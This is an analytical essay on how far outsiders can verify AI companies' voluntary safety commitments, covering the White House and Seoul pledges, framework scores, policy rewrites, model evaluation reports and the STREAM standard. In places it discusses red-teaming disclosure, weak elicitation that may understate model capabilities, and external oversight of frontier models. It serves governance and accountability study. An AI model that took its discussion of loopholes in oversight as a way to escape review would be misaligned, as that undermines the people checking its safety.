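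They then scored all 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship model. A company got the point if its documents showed it had met the criterion, and zero if the evidence was missing or insufficient.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The team calls this substantial agreement, but it isn't very high for a yes-or-no question. The whole team settled the remaining cases by discussion. The researchers were still refining their criteria while scoring, and they blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' ambiguous wording. If two people who have studied the text closely disagree about a quarter of the cases, an ordinary reader has little chance of recognising a breach.

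The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
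|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Securing model weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |

The paper gives two different average scores for securing model weights. The average is 17% in the abstract, with 11 companies at zero, and 22.9% in the detailed results, with ten at zero. They differ because the abstract's figure counts Palantir as a zero, while the detailed results give it full marks by default because the researchers found no sign that it develops frontier models. The 17% average is the better guide to how much the companies had disclosed, since Palantir's full marks don't reflect any disclosure.

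"Third-party reporting" here refers to bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report flaws, rather than to independent evaluation. The red-teaming score of 35% is more relevant to evaluation. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering all the listed risks.

The 64% score for public reporting is inflated because every company got a point for describing what its model can do, which it would have done anyway to sell the model. Only five companies published safety evaluations for severe risks, and only five published results of adversarial testing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI did both.

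### How a company wins or loses a point

The indicator for adversarial testing comes from the promise to publish the results of tests of a model's fitness for deployment. A company gets the point only if it publishes the results, rather than just describing the testing.

Google, Amazon and Meta did not get the point because they described their testing without publishing the results. Google's technical report on Gemini mentions three types of external testing, Amazon's report on its Nova models describes human, automated, internal and external red-teaming, and Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 explains only the methods. Cohere published results, but for a standard test of toxicity and bias, which the researchers did not count as adversarial testing. OpenAI got the point because its system card for the o1 model reports what external red-teamers found, and Anthropic got it for publishing red-teaming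 results in an addendum on Claude 3.5.

This indicator is the study at its best because the criterion closely matches the commitment, anyone can check the documents, and Google could have gained the point by publishing a page of findings. However, the indicator doesn't measure the quality of the tests. A company that published the results of one weak test would score the same as one that published results from a year of hard tests.

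### Problems with the scoring

A company that scored zero may have kept its promise without publishing any evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only the public-reporting commitment obliged companies to disclose anything. They argue that it is still fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made prominent public promises and say they support transparency. They also point out that at least one company met each of the indicators for securing model weights, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

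The reply is more convincing for some commitments than for others. A company may have excellent defences against insiders without saying anything about them, but if it promised to publish test results for a model that was in scope and didn't, it broke the promise. Zeros for reporting are therefore much stronger evidence of a broken commitment than zeros for security, although the abstract highlights the security score.

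The yes-or-no format also produces odd results for external red-teaming. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI all got this point only for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public contest. IBM hired an outside company to test its Granite model but did not get the point, because it published no details of the testing method. The contest took place in August 2023, more than a year before Stability AI released the model the study used to score it. It was also a month before those four companies signed the commitments, so the point can't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

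The researchers concede that yes-or-no indicators can be reductive, but they chose them to make scoring less subjective. They also published a justification for every score so that others could re-score the companies. Those justifications are probably more useful than the percentages, because they expose the study's weaknesses. For example, Google and Amazon lost the point for covering all the listed risks partly because the researchers found no tests of tool use. Anthropic received the point, although its justification doesn't mention tool use either.

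The bug-bounty score has a more serious problem. Companies committed to setting up bounties, contests or prizes for AI systems *or* adding AI systems to an existing bounty programme. The study made each option a separate indicator, so Google, Meta, Amazon, Adobe and Inflection got half marks for doing one, although they had promised only one. If either option is enough, half of the 16 companies kept this commitment in full, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

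Some signatories don't build frontier models. The study scored Palantir on a software platform and Scale AI on Donovan, a tool for military and intelligence planning. It gave companies full marks for watermarking if they made no images or sound. Default marks of this kind account for 36 of the 256 points awarded. Excluding those cases, the companies earned just under half of the available points, so the default marks have little effect on the overall average.

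Microsoft lost a point because its report on Phi-4 had no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But the July text, which Microsoft signed, covers only models beyond the industry frontier. Phi-4 is a small model and was probably outside that scope, in which case Microsoft had not promised to publish those results.

The study is good evidence of what companies disclosed but weaker evidence of which ones broke a promise, partly because of how the commitments were written. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to companies' roles, so that a company without its own models isn't asked to secure model weights. Companies would report publicly on what they had done, for example six months after signing, and state which actions they would not have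 taken without the commitments. That last disclosure would be the hardest to verify, but it would have addressed the problem with the red-teaming contest.

### After the change of administration

In 2023, the Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it set up no mechanism to monitor them, and it left office in January 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that he did not undo the voluntary commitments. By then, many of the signatories had made further promises at the Seoul summit. The new administration reached its own agreement with companies in 2026.

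Under both 2023 texts, companies intend the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The texts don't specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they cover substantially the same issues. California now regulates frontier developers, so two companies with identical obligations could disagree about whether their commitments have lapsed.

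Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has kept the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues praise the company's web page on its voluntary commitments as an example for others because it matches commitments to actions. An archived copy from Anthropic, marked as last updated in November 2024, includes the White House commitments as the fourth item in a list at the bottom. Each section of the page names the commitments it relates to, but no section names the White House commitments.

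In early 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that the commitments had disappeared from a page on Anthropic's website, though a separate White House pledge on sexual abuse images was still there, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Removing the commitments from the page did not break them, and Clark's statement is better evidence of the company's position than the deletion, although he made it only after outsiders had noticed the change.

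The 2023 commitments were public, but they lacked criteria for identifying a breach. Outsiders had to write their own, and even the people who did so often disagreed. The companies also had no duty to announce changing or dropping a commitment, so the public had to rely on a watchdog checking a website.

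## The 2024 Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The 16 included all seven of the first White House signatories, as well as companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

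*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), announced by the British and South Korean governments, goes further than the White House commitments. Companies promise to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be "intolerable", explain how they chose them and give examples. They also promise to set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguard can bring the risk back below it. According to a closing note, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and companies promise to publish their reasons whenever their approach changes. Neither of the 2023 texts included comparable provisions.

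The commitments are weaker on outside evaluation. Companies "should" consider independent evaluators' results "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the text. A company can't break a promise worded that way, and the same is true of the Frontier Model Forum's "where appropriate".

### How the disclosure exception works

In paragraph VII, companies promise public transparency about how they carry out the other commitments. But they may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

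Suppose a company concludes that a new model falls just short of its cyberattack threshold. It has a transcript of the model breaking into a test network, a table of scores, and a record of the computing power it used for elicitation. The company can withhold the transcript because it could help an attacker. The scores probably fall under neither exception. The elicitation record is more difficult to classify because rivals could learn something about the company's costs from it, but readers need it to judge how hard the testers tried.

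When deciding whether to publish its elicitation record, the company weighs its own commercial interest against the public's interest in checking its work, and nobody reviews the decision. It doesn't even have to disclose that it used the exception, so a reader who finds no record can't tell whether the company withheld one or never kept one. The exception's wording is also ambiguous. The proportionality test may apply only to commercial secrets, in which case any increase in risk, however small, would justify withholding information.

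Under the Seoul commitments, companies "should still share" the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". This could work well for the transcript, but the public has no way of knowing whether a government received anything.

Paragraph VIII covers the role of outsiders, and the exception doesn't apply to it. A company has to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and whether it follows that framework. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so, which would still be useful to readers.

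By May 2024 there was already some reason to doubt that voluntary commitments would be kept. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit in Bletchley Park to let governments test models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico had reported a few weeks before Seoul that three of them had yet to give the UK institute that access. The British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

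### Who published a framework

Publication by a fixed date should be the easiest part of the text to check, but the record is incomplete even here.

The UK government added more companies to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, and METR counts four later signatories, for a total of 20. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists twelve companies as having kept the promise to publish: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It lists six as having signed but not published: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

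IBM and Samsung, both original signatories, appear on neither list. METR's December 2025 count includes the same twelve publishers, which suggests that IBM and Samsung had no framework either, though they might argue that another policy document qualifies. Of the 16 original signatories, ten had published a framework, four had not, and the status of two is unclear.

It is harder to establish which companies published on time. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. xAI had only a draft by February 2025 and released the final version in August, so it was either on time or six months late, depending on whether a draft counts. Stelling and colleagues record that the other eight published, but not when. The Seoul text doesn't make anyone responsible for keeping a register, and without a record of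 the dates, a missed deadline has little effect.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve frameworks and looked for nine common elements. The right-hand column lists the companies whose frameworks lacked each one.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Accountability measures | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
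| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| When and how often to evaluate | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Most of the gaps are in the parts an outsider would need to catch a breach. Five companies published frameworks without committing to draw out a model's full capabilities, so they could run weak tests without breaking their promises. Cohere's framework sets no conditions for halting development or deployment, although every signatory had agreed to set out processes for handling a model that reached its thresholds.

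The Seoul commitments let companies define thresholds by model capabilities, estimated risk, or the safeguards in place, so a framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break them. NVIDIA, for example, scores risk by multiplying likelihood, severity, and observability. But the three companies without capability thresholds still have to show that someone could tell when a model had exceeded their thresholds.

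METR's table records only whether a safety framework includes an element, so "Accountability measures" covers both a firm promise of an annual outside audit and a statement that the company may consult experts. Measuring that difference requires scoring the wording of each commitment.

### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A score of 0% means the company doesn't mention the subject, 10% that it barely does, and 50% that it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded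 "we will".

One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 scores. They published the reasoning and quotations behind each score.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
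| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

These scores are very low, partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score only 51%, which is a fairer target than 100%. The median company scored 18%, still far below that target.

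The ranking in the middle of the table deserves little weight. The paper gives two different scores for OpenAI's governance (35% and 39%) and for Meta's analysis (27% and 30%). SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The paper discloses this, and readers can check G42's scores against the published reasoning.

The assessment covers only what the frameworks promise, so a careful company scores badly if its framework lacks detail, and a company can ignore a good framework and still score well. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model report.

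The companies did worst at preparing for risks they hadn't already listed. Eight scored 0% on looking for new kinds of risk and the other four scored 10%. The median score on measures against losing control of a model was 6%, mostly because the companies described research plans instead of safeguards.

All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that number, an outsider can't show that a release decision broke the framework.

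### What the frameworks promise on outside review

Every company scored 0% on one criterion, which was whether its framework promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. A company could therefore have censored an evaluator without breaking its framework, though the scores don't show that any company did.

The scores for other kinds of outside review vary more. G42 got 90% for committing to annual external audits. Anthropic got 75% for a roughly annual review, which covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions about risk were right. OpenAI got 50%, mainly for outside checks of its security and safeguards.

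Very few companies promise to let outsiders repeat their capability tests. Anthropic scored highest on this at 50%, followed by OpenAI at 25%, and each company decides whether to allow it. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to its test protocols.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

A company can also loosen a promise by rewriting it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". After the revision of 15 April 2025, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

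The first of these changes is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a dangerous model if its protections were good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before OpenAI releases a model with a High capability. Both rules depend on OpenAI's own judgement of its safeguards, but the old one at least required OpenAI to state a grade for the remaining risk, which a reader could compare with the limit.

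The allowance for rivals matters more because an outsider can no longer judge OpenAI's conduct from its own documents alone. The outsider also needs to know what a competitor released and how well the competitor protected it.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. It argued that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for severe harm and said it would rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the old Critical threshold described a model that could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI also dropped the earlier framework's workstream for finding new categories of risk, which helps explain the low scores on unknown risks.

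In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for minimising risk and clearer guidance on its evaluation, governance and disclosure. The new version is easier to follow, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, points out that the framework doesn't yet specify responses to Critical thresholds or detail the capability tests.

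OpenAI became more specific about outside review but kept its discretion. In the first version of its framework, OpenAI made its Preparedness team responsible for coordinating third-party auditing. The 2025 version provides for independent security audits of models with High capability, and for outside tests of safeguards if OpenAI considers them necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available". It doesn't give the testers a right to publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

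### Changes without an explanation

Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating" AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The new version compares the rate with "historical rates" and drops the example. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed itself to consider competitors' risk levels when deciding on a release.

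xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout. Its February 2025 draft committed it to having outside red teams test its safeguards, but the August version says only that it may give vetted red teams unredacted copies of its publications. It also dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If they are right, both companies fell short of the Seoul promise to publish their reasons, one of the few parts of the text that outsiders can check using only public documents.

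### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic has the longest record of revisions and explains them in the most detail. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed from the start to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* spelled this out for the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft. If a model needed those protections and Anthropic didn't have them, the company would not train models of equal or greater ability: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". In the worst case, it would delete the model's weights.

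That version also had an escape clause in a footnote. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the more ambitious industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor in building highly capable models. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a good case that those models are safe, and Anthropic hasn't yet matched those competitors.

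The change reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it could point to a reckless competitor. The new policy requires a pause only if Anthropic has evidence about competitors that it acknowledges it often won't have. Outsiders have even less of that evidence, so almost nobody could show that Anthropic should have paused and didn't.

The new policy is stronger on outside review, though. Under the old one, Anthropic promised to seek experts' input on assessments, along with the annual review of procedure. The new one keeps the procedural review and adds an external review of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted report and publish their view of its reasoning and redactions. They may also publish anything else that isn't confidential, including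 complaints about how Anthropic treated them. None of the frameworks that SaferAI scored included this commitment, so SaferAI's 0% for Anthropic on this point is out of date.

The weakness is in what triggers external review, which is compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its leadership, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that oversees the company's mission) decides whether the redactions are significant. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its current models didn't yet require such a review, though it was already running pilots. METR's review of part of the first risk report therefore went beyond what the policy required.

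Anthropic has since adjusted these terms several times, and two of the changes make the review harder to avoid. In April 2026 it let the trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. In July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised to disclose the existence of every redaction.

Two other changes in July had the opposite effect. Anthropic had promised to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, who could object if the public version omitted too much. The minimum is now 200 employees. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research, which determines whether a model is highly capable. A model no longer crosses it if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a sensible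 aim. But the same threshold triggers compulsory external review, so the revision also changed when that review is required.

### Early rules and careless rivals

Anthropic defends its rewrite with two main arguments. One is that it wrote the early rules before anyone knew how to test for the dangers they described. It found that when a model came close to a threshold, it could be impossible to tell whether the model had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished.

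The other argument is that if a careful company pauses while the rest carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Some of the safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

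The first argument applies to many of the revisions. Anthropic's published history of its policy (2026) includes a review of the policy's first year, in which the company admitted several small breaches. One set of evaluations was three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and in one domain the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic then removed the fixed margin because nobody could calculate it with confidence. It would be unreasonable to keep holding a company to a number that turned out to have no basis.

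It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which critics could see as moving a deadline after missing it. But Anthropic reported the delay itself, and outsiders would probably never have known otherwise. Of the companies with frameworks, it has come closest to disclosing departures from them, which is the subject of the last of the eight questions.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, the same month it first had to apply that standard to a model. It argued that someone trying to build a weapon was more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. This may well be correct, but the timing is uncomfortable, because Anthropic could have made this argument about which threats matter long before the standard took effect.

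The competition argument at least partly justifies the weakened pause commitment. A promise to stop regardless of what others do could leave the world with the same dangerous models and one fewer careful developer. OpenAI's allowance for rivals rests on similar reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

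But Anthropic's old footnote already covered the case of a reckless competitor, and the company acknowledged in February 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the duty to pause and, if it needed the exception, invoked it publicly and explained why. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as abandoning earlier promises, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, thinks the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake from the start. That defence is more candid than the claim that only circumstances had changed, but it does little for anyone who relied on the original promise.

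Neither argument explains why Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils or why xAI withdrew its promise of outside testing. A company can let evaluators publish without a mature science of evaluation. This takes some time and carries some risk of leaks, but it is a far smaller burden than halting development while rivals continue. Anthropic's rewrite supports this, since the same document gave outside reviewers more freedom and removed the unconditional pause.

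Whether outsiders can verify the Seoul commitments depends mainly on whether they could recognise a breach and whether companies disclose their revisions. The companies that published frameworks made their promises public, but they kept the power to decide when a threshold or an exception applied. Anthropic's record of changes lets outsiders see that it weakened its promise to pause, though none of them could have prevented it.

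## The evaluation reports published with new models

A company writes its safety framework before the models it covers exist. Evidence that it did the promised testing becomes available only when it releases a model and publishes a report on it. Some reports have come out weeks after the model's release, and some models have never had one.

To check a claim such as "this model is below our biology threshold", a reader needs to know:

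- which version of the model the testers used, and which safeguards were active
- what the tasks were like, ideally with an example
- how hard the testers tried to get a high score, including the number of attempts and the budget
- what tools the model had
- how well people with stated qualifications did on the same tasks
- which score would have worried the company, and why that one
- how far the score might move if someone ran the test again
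- who wrote, ran and graded the test

Any one of these can reverse the meaning of a score. A model that gets 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting looks fairly harmless if working virologists get 90%, and worrying if they get 30%. If the model refused a third of the questions, it may be much more capable than its score suggests.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues turned requirements like these into the 28 criteria of STREAM, with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Graders give a model report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, so it wouldn't cover the expert ratings that largely decided the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1.

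The criterion on model versions is typical. A company gets half a point if it states which versions it tested, whether any of them was identical to the released model, and whether the safeguards were on. If it tested only other versions, it gets the full point if it also estimates how their abilities differ from the released model's. A short description in words is enough, so Anthropic's remark that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 shows somewhat stronger weaknesses would probably count.

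McCaslin and colleagues would ideally like models tested both with and without safeguards, because attackers may find a way past the safeguards. They also note that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than models without them, perhaps because the training that stops a model refusing also damages it. A helpful-only version may therefore not show the most a model can do.

The standard illustrates thresholds with an invented example. A company tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert-level skill. It chose 60% because science undergraduates score that much, and because the multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of danger and would call for further tests. If the model then scored 75%, the company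 couldn't use this test to argue that the model was safe, and any reader could see why.

A company gets credit only for information in its model report, even if it published more elsewhere. For example, it loses the points for a human expert baseline if the benchmark's creators measured one but the report leaves it out. The rule is strict, but readers shouldn't have to gather the evidence from a dozen papers.

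A company can omit dangerous details without penalty if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report.

STREAM grades only how well a company reports its evaluations, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a very poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A full description would still let a biologist recognize that the test was poor.

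### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard, which the three helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. All three reports predate STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to meet its checklist.

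Two of the three researchers graded most of the benchmarks separately, and all three then settled the differences. Only one researcher did the initial grading for Gemini. The researchers sent their findings to the companies for comment before finalising them.

| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the report | 16 April | 22 May | 27 June |
| Criteria met at least partly, per benchmark | 11 of 20 on one, 8 of 22 on another | at most 11 of 23 | at most 5 of 19 |
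| Human scores on the virology test | yes | yes | no |
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | no | no | yes |
| An example question | no | no | no |
| Full details of elicitation | no | no | no |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | no | no | no |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 to compare. For 16 of those, at least one company met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of the 16, at least one company met it fully. Reed and colleagues conclude that the companies could improve a good deal just by copying each other. For example, Google could have added human scores to its virology results, and the other two companies could have added confidence intervals.

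The missing human scores matter most for Google's conclusion. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six benchmarks, and the new model did somewhat better on each. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three benchmarks and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is slightly unfair to the humans, because they took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Even so, readers who see the expert scores will want to know why Google thinks the model falls short of a dangerous level, and Google's original chart gave them no reason to ask.

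For its report on o3, OpenAI used an easier version of SecureBio's virology test that had probably stopped distinguishing between good models. Each question had one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires a model to pick every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might hide a difference. It did clearly explain a format change for another benchmark, which it had converted from multiple choice to open answers.

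Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons but published no example question. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan several steps ahead, and the same score would be much more alarming if it had to plan. Publishing one question with the pathogen's name blacked out would have settled this, with little risk of compromising the other 32.

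### Results that don't explain the verdict

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued that most of the same generation of reports didn't support the companies' claims that their models were safe. His main reason was that the companies rarely explained how they got from the scores to that conclusion.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to make known biological threats. Of the four biology tests it reported, o3 scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results put the model just below the threshold instead of above it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models didn't do well enough at professional-level hacking challenges, although its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. It didn't say what score would have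 been enough.

Anthropic published thresholds for many individual tests, but Stein-Perlman couldn't work out what most of them meant, or which test results had led Anthropic to conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need the stronger safeguards it applied to Opus 4. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was the weaker of the two, which is true but doesn't show that it was weak enough to do without those safeguards.

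Stein-Perlman also suspected that companies were getting low scores by not trying very hard. On part of a benchmark for AI research, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an earlier Claude model, while METR got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic had noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked the worst examples, since outsiders can't see enough to do a systematic comparison.

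One reader defended the high thresholds but agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning. The reader argued that benchmarks don't require the long memory or on-the-job learning that a real project does, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use to an attacker. This may well be right, and Anthropic later made a similar argument when it called its RNA test "necessary but insufficient". But it is a reason to stop treating such tests as evidence of safety once models pass them. The company then has to rely on something else and tell readers what that is.

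Another objection was that nobody has the authority to decide what a "good" evaluation is. STREAM avoids this problem by asking only for disclosure. Stein-Perlman also mainly asks for disclosure. He wants companies to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and name the results that would change their minds, and he thinks this should be easy.

Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to the companies on that last point, and accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of committing to a numerical threshold. They would settle for the company publishing, in advance, an indicative list of results that would suggest a higher risk than it expects. The company could revise the list as it learned more. Anthropic's complaint that its most accurate tests change often is a good argument against a binding threshold but a weak one against a list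 that can be revised.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

The arguments so far assume that a report exists. On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free and published nothing about its safety testing. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reports that on 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company hadn't published a model card because it considered the model an "experimental" release. Fortune (2025) asked whether Google had submitted the model to American or British government evaluators and got no direct answer, though a spokesperson said the model had undergone testing before release.

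Google published its first model card on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The six-page card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, according to TIME, Google replaced it with a 17-page version that referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. The report that Reed and colleagues graded came out on 27 June.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, they asked Google for three changes:

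- to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
- to publish safety reports on a set timetable
- to name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, with the dates

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It told Nolan that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But it told TIME that it had shared the model with U.K. AISI only after the release on 25 March. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the first would probably have assumed that the government had tested the model before its release.

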